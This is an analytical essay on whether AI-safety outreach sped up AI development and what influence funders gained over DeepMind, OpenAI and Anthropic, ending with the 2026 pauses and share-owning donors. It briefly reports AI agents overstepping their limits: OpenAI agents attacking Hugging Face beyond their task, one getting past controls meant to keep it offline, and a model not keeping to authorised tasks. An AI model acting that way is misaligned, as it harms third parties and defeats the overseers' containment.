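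The model also assumes that only the winner's AI matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage", ABC News reported. Russell was a paid expert for Musk's side, though many people in the field agree with him. Language models haven't worked that way so far. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 within about a year of OpenAI finishing it, and suffered no obvious lasting harm from coming second.

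### Guesses about the whole effect

The largest estimates come from people in the AI safety movement, writing in online discussions. One put the time lost because of OpenAI at three to seven years. Another, who was very angry about the speedup, thought the movement as a whole had sped AI up by about five years in expectation. A third put the chance of a speedup of more than a decade at only about 3%, arguing that computers would have become cheap enough within ten years for someone to try the same things.

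Someone else doubted even the five-year figure. They expected that if the movement had given AGI research a ten-year head start, latecomers would have reached AGI less than four years behind, because video games and other industries would still have paid for better chips, leaving an overhang to exploit. That implies a k below 0.4.

None of these estimates is rigorous. Cottier explained his method and gave ranges, but he was estimating the effect of publishing a few papers. Christiano and his critic showed their arithmetic for ChatGPT, but guessed their starting numbers. The estimates of several years come with short arguments at most, and nobody has published calculations to support them.

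They are also hard to reconcile with the evidence about GPT-3. With p and k both at 0.5, Cottier's six-month estimate gives an acceleration of a month and a half, and his full range gives about one week to four and a half months. Even with p at 0.8 and k at 0.75, a single company could speed AI up by five years only if m were 100 months. That would mean nobody would have matched GPT-3 until about September 2028 without OpenAI, which seems very unlikely because Google had already trained Meena by January 2020. A total of several years is more plausible if you think that DeepMind wouldn't have existed either, and that Google would have taken little interest in AGI without the two companies.

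## What influence concerned funders and executives gained

Even a few weeks' acceleration needs a benefit to justify it, and defenders of the outreach most often cite influence. Worried funders and founders sought a say in how the AI companies behaved through an ethics board, a seat on a non-profit's board, shares in a start-up and a trust. People can easily believe they have influence when everybody agrees, so the useful evidence comes from occasions when a company stood to lose money, staff or its lead by being cautious.

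### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, when Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, and they used it to get the ethics board that first met at SpaceX.

The founders then spent years trying to secure independent oversight of DeepMind inside Google, an effort known as Project Mario. Mallaby describes it in a chapter of his Hassabis biography, which was excerpted in Colossus magazine. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had suggested the kind of legal structure non-profits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks.

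By then the founders had little bargaining power. Google was paying for DeepMind's research and owned its computers. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have had to start again without that funding or those computers. The time to insist on independence was before the sale, but they secured only a board that could stop operating while Google still owned DeepMind.

Hassabis concluded that "Safety isn't about governance structures" after failing to get the structure he wanted. The view is convenient for him, because as head of Google's AI research he would have had to answer to an independent board. He may still be right that a careful chief executive matters more than a committee.

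DeepMind's early investors had even less say. Semafor describes Tallinn as a backer and board member of the company, but Google bought out the shareholders in 2014. After that, any influence the AI safety movement had over DeepMind depended on what DeepMind's founders and staff believed.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation made a bigger proposal, which became the 2017 grant of $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money paid for. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy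 problems and "high-quality basic research". Basic research is a surprising priority for a safety funder, since most of OpenAI's research was then about making AI more capable.

The foundation gave so much mainly because it thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that only worked on reducing the risks. It also hoped to make safety work more respectable and to get to know the leading researchers. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but that made the grant valuable only if the partnership changed what OpenAI did.

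Open Philanthropy planned to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The most informative public answer may be in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, from someone who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. This person found it "pretty tough" to establish what difference any one director makes, but said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. That is a modest result for a $30 million grant justified by the partnership, although the same person thought there might be legal limits on what anyone could disclose.

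The same person was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. It would probably have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. If so, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors.

Another participant was less sure that the money had done no harm. They compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of getting an extremely impressive model. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, 30 more would raise its chance of at least one success from about 63% to 73%. If it could afford 1,000, it would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in funding, but Musk's donations came to less than 5% of that, so the first case is probably closer to the truth. Someone who had sat on the board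 of Vicarious, another AI lab, rejected the comparison because Vicarious's investors had kept paying for an exciting story and small milestones.

The board seat may also have been worth less than it seemed. According to one account in the discussion, Altman offered it casually and wouldn't have minded much if Open Philanthropy had said no. If so, OpenAI probably didn't expect the new director to obstruct it.

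Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. The movement thus lost an experienced director at OpenAI because of its closeness to Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Outsiders have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her. Musk had left the board in 2018 after failing to win control of the company.

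### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They had broad formal power, because a non-profit controlled the company and its directors could remove the chief executive without investors' approval.

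Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a mass resignation would probably have stopped the sale. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

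The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and growth, as it is often described. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the directors can't have had much influence over its timing, whatever their reasons for dismissing Altman a year later.

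The argument about Altman's candour continued in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility by citing testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI. If that is right, the original arrangement could not have lasted once OpenAI needed large sums.

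OpenAI's non-profit still has some control over the company, but less than before. Its board remained OpenAI's highest authority after the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). If the non-profit's board tried to block a product release, it would largely be the same people reviewing their own decision.

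### Tallinn's director and Anthropic's trust

Tallinn refused a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Semafor that he had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, to have one because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until 2024.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and had a representative on its board, but this did not win him the company's public endorsement of a pause. In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, asked AI companies to pause for six months. Anthropic didn't sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy.

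He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer the technology, but by April 2023 he had decided that "Plan A failed". He complained of "a dissonance" between what executives feared in private and what they would support in public. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Few people had tried harder to gain influence through investment, and he had no obvious reason to understate what he had achieved.

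Anthropic's founders tried to build a stronger check than one friendly director. The company publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its board. This avoids some of the problems at OpenAI, because the trustees pick directors without having to run anything. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust also can't stop employees from leaving, and OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to leave.

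Anthropic had also made a promise that outsiders could hold it to. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

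A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when its rivals are close behind. Anthropic withdrew its promise for just those cases, after five years in which safety-minded founders ran the company and safety-minded investors held shares in it. This is one of the clearest pieces of evidence against the view that such people can hold a company back.

Anthropic has a serious defence. In June 2026 it argued that one company stopping alone would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic added that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", so a company that cheated could inherit the lead. If this is true, as it may well be, influence over one company can't achieve much restraint until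 somebody persuades or forces the others to hold back too, and a seat on Anthropic's board doesn't help much with that.

### Safety teams and published research

The funders hoped for safety research inside the companies as well as restraint. The research has been easier to get, because it seldom conflicts with growth and sometimes helps it. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, and Anthropic later developed "Constitutional AI", a way of training a model to follow a written set of principles. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on the risks of their models. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, says these reports often contain information that is embarrassing for the companies, alarming or enlightening. He doubts that the reports restrain anyone, because a company could meet the requirements while disclosing little.

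The research needed computers and staff, and these were harder to protect. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. That amount was fixed, so if the company's computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, roughly the growth rate for training leading models, the team's share would fall to about 0.06% by 2027. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

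Amodei believes a careful company can also change its rivals, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he writes that many recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become "much more interested" in adopting the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may say what they think Anthropic wants to hear.

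This account of influence is believable, though it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. It also suggests that rivals will copy practices that help them hire and require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety policy, but are much less likely to copy a four-month delay.

### Signing statements

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, released in May 2023, was a success for the campaigners. TIME listed Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories. Two months earlier, none of their companies had agreed to pause AI development when an open letter called for it. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance" and then signed a statement of 22 words. Meyer thought the brevity appealed to the executives because it let them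 promote the technology's power without limiting what they could do next.

That seems a fair description of what the signers gave up. Their signatures were still useful, since politicians find it harder to dismiss a danger that the heads of the industry have acknowledged. The signing is also one of the acts that the movement did most to bring about. Campaigners wrote the sentence and collected the names, and donors funded the work, all without anyone needing to own shares in an AI company.

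The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", went further. Its signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause.

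akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day the letter appeared, with 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |

Anthropic supplied almost half of the names, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. This fits the idea that the movement influenced who went to work at Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous, so some of them may have felt that signing even a letter this mild was risky.

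OpenAI endorsed the general idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but it placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company gives up nothing by agreeing to this, but its employees may remember the promise. In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that they could overturn a decision by threatening to leave, and they may not always use that power in favor of growth.

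### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He had argued for safety measures for years, but calling for a slowdown was a change of position, since the company he heads had dropped its pledge to pause seven months earlier. He asked companies to let in outside evaluators, asked democratic governments and the industry to agree on limits, and asked the United States to seek coordination with China.

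Amodei gave two reasons for the change, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI had begun helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks far beyond their assigned task at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The movement's writers had predicted both kinds of trouble long before, which may have made Amodei quicker to see them as warnings. But they had made the same predictions in 2016 and 2021, whereas the events themselves were new in 2026.

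A call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of restraint when it comes from one of the leading companies. If all companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and rules that are expensive to follow may hurt smaller rivals most. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may have been sincere, but he could have written the essay for any of these reasons, so what Anthropic then gave up is better evidence.

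Anthropic had committed to one of the proposed steps, using outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also endorsed the essay but said research itself was unlikely to slow.

In October six employees of the evaluation group METR began working inside Anthropic with company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms:

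- METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.
- Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies also choose their own evaluators.

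Even so, six outsiders with a right to publish are more than any funder had secured at a leading AI company before. Safety-minded donors helped make the arrangement possible. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded and donors supported. Their money paid for people who knew how to examine an AI model, and those people were available when the companies finally agreed to let someone in. The donors gained more influence this way than Tallinn reported gaining from his shares, and they didn't have to fund an AI developer.

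### The delays and pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence for the defenders is that both companies held things back in 2026 at some cost to themselves:

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its model Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
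| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | From September, until it had better safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

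OpenAI's pauses all came after its models misbehaved. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September another agent got past controls meant to keep it off the internet. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks. A company with no history of worrying about superintelligence might also stop when its software breaks into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI may have stopped sooner or for longer because of its staff's beliefs, but the incidents are enough to explain why it stopped at all.

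Anthropic's latest delay is different because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research, were to follow. Moving them means giving up work they could have done to improve the product.

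*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, is skeptical of the training delay Amodei announced. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although the post concedes that an index change was forcing some funds to buy that day.

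The same blogger gives the best reason to think the delay is genuine. Anthropic had already disclosed it in October, in the document it filed before selling shares, and warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That document is more trustworthy than an essay because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Amodei has also written that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos. He is the only source for that estimate, but four months is a long time to keep a leading model off the market.

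Amodei's promise about self-improving AI is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, or fewer if researchers can do other useful work in the meantime. Amodei called the promise an experiment and a small first step.

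These delays are about as long as the speedup that Christiano and his critic attributed to ChatGPT's release, which they thought was weeks or months. A six-week delay at Anthropic would cancel much of that speedup if it slowed the whole field by six weeks. It probably won't slow the field that much, because other companies are still training models and Anthropic may catch up after January.

### What else could explain the restraint

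The American government imposed larger delays in 2026 than any worried investor had. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials can impose such delays without holding shares, and on several companies at once. Campaigners may have helped persuade officials to take AI seriously, but the immediate reason for the delays was the models' capabilities.

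Commercial interest explains some of the rest. Better security protects both the public and Anthropic's models from thieves, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid a disaster.

Meta offers a rough comparison with Anthropic, because its AI research owes much less to the movement. Nobody from Meta signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, but its chief scientist and about 60 colleagues signed the letter on pacing AI in July 2026. Three years of rapid progress and one alarming break-in seem a much likelier cause of that change than early outreach. Outreach probably made more difference to the 533 signatures from Anthropic, by bringing together people who were ready to sign before the break-in.

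## Whether outreach to the wealthy still speeds AI up

In 2010, hardly any investor would fund an attempt to build AGI, so an introduction to the right person could save a founder months or years. Founders no longer have that problem. But advocates still talk to rich people about AI risk, and some of those people are far richer than anyone the early movement reached.

### Donations beside today's spending

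Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up 77% on 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet then raised their plans in July. Even at the lower figure, the four firms were spending almost $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would get through some of the sums in this history very quickly:

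| Sum | Amount | Time the four firms take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind, 2010 | $2.25 million | Under 2 minutes |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 22 minutes |
| Anthropic's first funding round, 2021 | $124 million | 1.5 hours |
| FTX's investment in Anthropic | $500 million | 6 hours |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 41 days |

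The AI companies also earn a lot of money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* put Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI told investors in October that it was earning $50 billion a year, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so the true figure is unclear.

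Safety donors give far less, though a full annual total is hard to find. One team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $41 million in 2024. Even $1 billion a year from all the field's donors, about five times those two sums combined, would be 0.14% of what the four firms spend.

Christiano roughly estimates that a lasting increase of 2% to 5% in AI investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. If we use $725 billion as a stand-in for total AI investment, an extra $100 million a year would bring it forward by about an hour. Gaining a week would take roughly an extra $15 billion to $18 billion every year. The $725 billion includes things like Amazon's warehouses and leaves out Chinese companies, so the calculation is only precise enough to distinguish hours from months.

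One participant in the March 2026 exchange about capacity-building made the same argument without the arithmetic. They said so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now put money and effort into AI that any future acceleration from the movement's programmes should be much smaller than the past effect.

Anthropic's stock market listing supports this. The company sold 956 million new shares, far more than planned, at a price above its target range, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If an advocate had persuaded one worried billionaire to buy or refuse shares, Anthropic would have raised almost the same amount.

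But demand for AI shares has limits. The Paypers reported that in early October likely buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Six days after the listing, Anthropic's shares briefly traded below their offer price.

Warnings may even have contributed to the fall. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reported that investors had become worried about a slowdown in AI development, partly because of what Amodei and Altman said in September. Investors were also worried about debt, the midterm elections and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, so it's hard to say how much the comments mattered. But an executive who takes a warning seriously enough to call publicly for a slowdown can drive investors away and make it harder for AI companies to raise money, whereas most critics of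 outreach assume it can only attract money.

A small speedup could still be a serious harm. If delaying AI by a month now would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, speeding it up by an hour would raise the risk by about seven in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to about 55,000 deaths. But a $100 million safety programme that causes such a speedup would still reduce risk overall if its work lowered the risk by more than seven in a million, and for $100 million it probably should.

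### Listeners who could still make a difference

An advocate could still speed AI up if the person they persuade controls tens of billions of dollars and moves them into AI from something else. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) holds $1 trillion, mostly in bonds and property. If it moves 5% of that into new data centres over three years, it adds about $17 billion a year, or roughly a week's acceleration at Christiano's rate. The effect would be smaller if chip factories were already at full capacity, because the extra money would then mostly raise the price of chips. There seems to be no documented case of a safety advocate having this effect on a sovereign fund, and bankers and AI executives visit these funds far more often than safety advocates do.

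Governments could have a larger effect, since they can also approve power stations and decide which countries may buy advanced chips. Some years ago, people in AI safety already worried that more attention to the subject would make the American government race to "beat China". Szilard's letter to Roosevelt is a reason to take that worry seriously. But governments can also make every company wait, as American officials did with two leading companies in 2026. An official who hears that AI may be the most dangerous technology ever invented might decide to race or to make companies wait, so what the advocate asks for matters a great deal.

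The newest billionaires work at the AI companies. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to create thousands of millionaires on paper and a few billionaires. These people already know that AI is powerful, so a warning is unlikely to draw their attention to it. But they could leave to start a company they consider safer, as Anthropic's founders did. The seven co-founders together held shares worth about $150 billion at the listing price, an average of about $21 billion each. Any of them could pay for a new lab without money from Jaan Tallinn or any other investor.

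### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has used his forecast of rapid AI progress as both a warning and investment advice. He worked for FTX's charitable fund in 2022 and then joined OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he disputes that account, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

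He then published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. In it he argued that AGI could arrive within a few years and predicted a global race to build the chips, data centres and power supplies for it. He also warned that AI companies had poor security and that superintelligence would be hard to control. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) reported that investors read the essay, as did researchers and policymakers.

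Later in 2024 he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on the companies that would profit if he was right. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* lists Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, among its early backers. The fund started with a few hundred million dollars. At its peak in 2026 it had $45 billion in assets, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026), though some reports say only about $20 billion.

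The fund had borrowed heavily, and it nearly collapsed when AI shares fell in July. Aschenbrenner had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reported that the fund had just over $10 billion left in November, mostly in private investments, including about $5 billion in Anthropic. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. Aschenbrenner made the superintelligence forecast himself, in a letter to his investors dated 24 November.

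It's hard to tell whether any of this made AI arrive sooner. Buying a company's shares on the stock market helps the company only if the higher price lets it raise more money later. This effect matters more for a small company, such as SharonAI, an Australian firm that rents out computing power for AI. Aschenbrenner's fund held about $441 million of its shares at the end of September. His influence went beyond his own fund because some investors copied his trades. Then he had to sell quickly in July, which probably made AI shares fall further.

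Aschenbrenner's letter also casts some doubt on the idea that everyone with money already believes in AI. According to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article about the letter, he spends half his day with financiers who think AI is finished and half with people in San Francisco who expect a model to take their job within a year. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that analysts expect Anthropic to earn about $130 billion in 2027, while Aschenbrenner's fund thinks Anthropic's sales could reach an annual rate of $420 billion to $1.2 trillion by the end of that year.

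Suppose the financiers came to agree with Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's share price doubled. If Anthropic sold as many new shares as it did in November, it would raise about $159 billion instead of $79 billion. At Christiano's rate, an extra $80 billion every year would bring AGI forward by about a month. So a forecast that changed investors' minds could still have a much larger effect than any donation. But Anthropic's actual sales will probably persuade more investors than an essay could, and Aschenbrenner's losses have not helped his reputation.

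### AI 2027 and Nvidia's share price

"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025, is a forecast meant more purely as a warning. In its story, a fictional American company automates its own research. In one ending the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills everyone, and in the other it slows down in time. The authors weren't raising money for a fund, and the first ending would be hard to read as an advertisement. Even so, the stock market in their story rises 30% in 2026, led by the fictional company and Nvidia, so a trader could ignore the warning and treat the forecast as a reason to buy Nvidia.

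People in the movement have argued about whether publishing short timelines speeds up AI development. In one online exchange, someone worried that investors who believed in short timelines but didn't care much about the danger would rush to put "briefcases full of cash" into the AI race. A writer whose paper may have prompted this worry replied that it hadn't happened. In his experience, very few people sincerely believe that AI companies will soon be able to impose a global dictatorship and aren't frightened by the prospect. Many more believe that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold in five years. Venture capitalists in that second group mostly can't afford to invest in the big labs, he said, so they back small start-ups that build products on the labs' models. He also hadn't noticed any jump in Nvidia's share price when his paper came out.

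He admitted that it was hard to say, and the test is very weak. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares often move by 2% in a day, or $60 billion, nobody would notice a paper that added $10 billion, or 0.3%, to its value. Investors might also have taken months to hear about the paper, or put their money into private companies, which have no public share price. A proper test would compare Nvidia with similar companies around the publication dates of many such forecasts. Even that would miss the case that worries people most, in which one extremely rich reader changes his mind.

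The author's point about start-ups is more useful but not completely reassuring. A start-up that builds on a lab's model pays the lab every time a customer uses it, so some of the venture capital reaches the lab as revenue. His claim that believers are nearly always frightened is also less reassuring than he suggests. Musk was frightened and co-founded OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner worked on controlling superintelligence before he invested in the companies trying to build it.

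He also noted that the people who contact him may not be typical. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than a published paper could give him. If so, publishing the paper does little harm, because the investors with the most money have already made up their minds.

### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the money that could soon go to AI safety comes from shares in Anthropic, an AI company. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the 80% pledge by Anthropic's co-founders at $112 billion, based on the listing price of $83 a share. About half of its staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* (2026).

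In October Anthropic also said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if shareholders agreed. The company says about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good by various means. Inquisitr, citing TechCrunch, reports that the fund, the staff pledges and the company's matching gifts could total $156 billion.

These sums are uncertain. In Anthropic's first seven trading days, its share price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10, so the founders' pledge was worth between about $100 billion and $155 billion. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing for about $1.9 billion. Under the listing's rules, holders may be able to sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December. Most of the pledged money is still in shares, and the pledge doesn't commit the founders to funding AI safety.

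If these donors gave a tenth of the $156 billion to safety over ten years, that would be about $1.6 billion a year, several times what the field's known large donors give now. This money is unlikely to speed AI up much, since even if it funded research that directly improved AI models, it would add very little to the industry's spending. The bigger worry is that owning the shares will influence what the donors pay for.

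This could happen without any greed. A donor might have pledged $1 billion of AI shares to charity and be considering a $5 million grant to campaign for a strict law. If the law halved the company's value, the donor's charities would lose $500 million. Even a completely selfless donor might decide the campaign wasn't worth it and instead fund research into making models more reliable, which protects both the public and the share price. Greed could also play a part, since a co-founder who gives away 80% still keeps about $4 billion on average.

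Anthropic's plans for its new fund show some of this difficulty. Anthropic promises in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This stops it from buying favourable laws with charitable money, but also from funding a campaign to restrain AI companies. The company's main example of what the fund might do is helping workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company, where it also has commercial value. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and it hasn't yet said how the fund will be governed or when it will start giving money away, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

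The board may also add 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion. After the first rise, it could hold 7% of $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion. Charities that hope for grants would have a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, and perhaps to keep quiet about its faults.

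A much smaller programme raises a similar concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for fellows to work at non-profits, and give at least 400 of those non-profits $10,000 each and free Claude credits. The programme helps the non-profits, but it also benefits Anthropic by getting them used to working with its product.

Owning shares in an AI company evidently doesn't stop everyone from supporting a slowdown or pause. Moskovitz, while owning Anthropic shares, has called for every leading company to slow down, and Tallinn, who invests in AI and donates the proceeds, wanted Anthropic to support a pause. Anthropic's stock market listing also gives donors an easy way out of the conflict of interest, because once they are free to sell their shares, they can give the money to independent organisations. An advocate could reasonably ask a rich Anthropic employee to do that. Selling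 shares to another investor doesn't change how much money Anthropic has, so the request should have almost no effect on the pace of AI.

### Whom to ask, and for what

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that advocates should start by asking "which specific people do you want to take which specific actions?" He compared outreach to selling software to hospitals, where a good salesman finds out who decides what each hospital buys and talks to that person, instead of advertising in medical magazines. Likewise, an advocate who wants an AI company to stop publishing its methods should find the few people who decide what it publishes and explain the reasoning to them fully. Wentworth thought their vague agreement that AI is dangerous wasn't enough.

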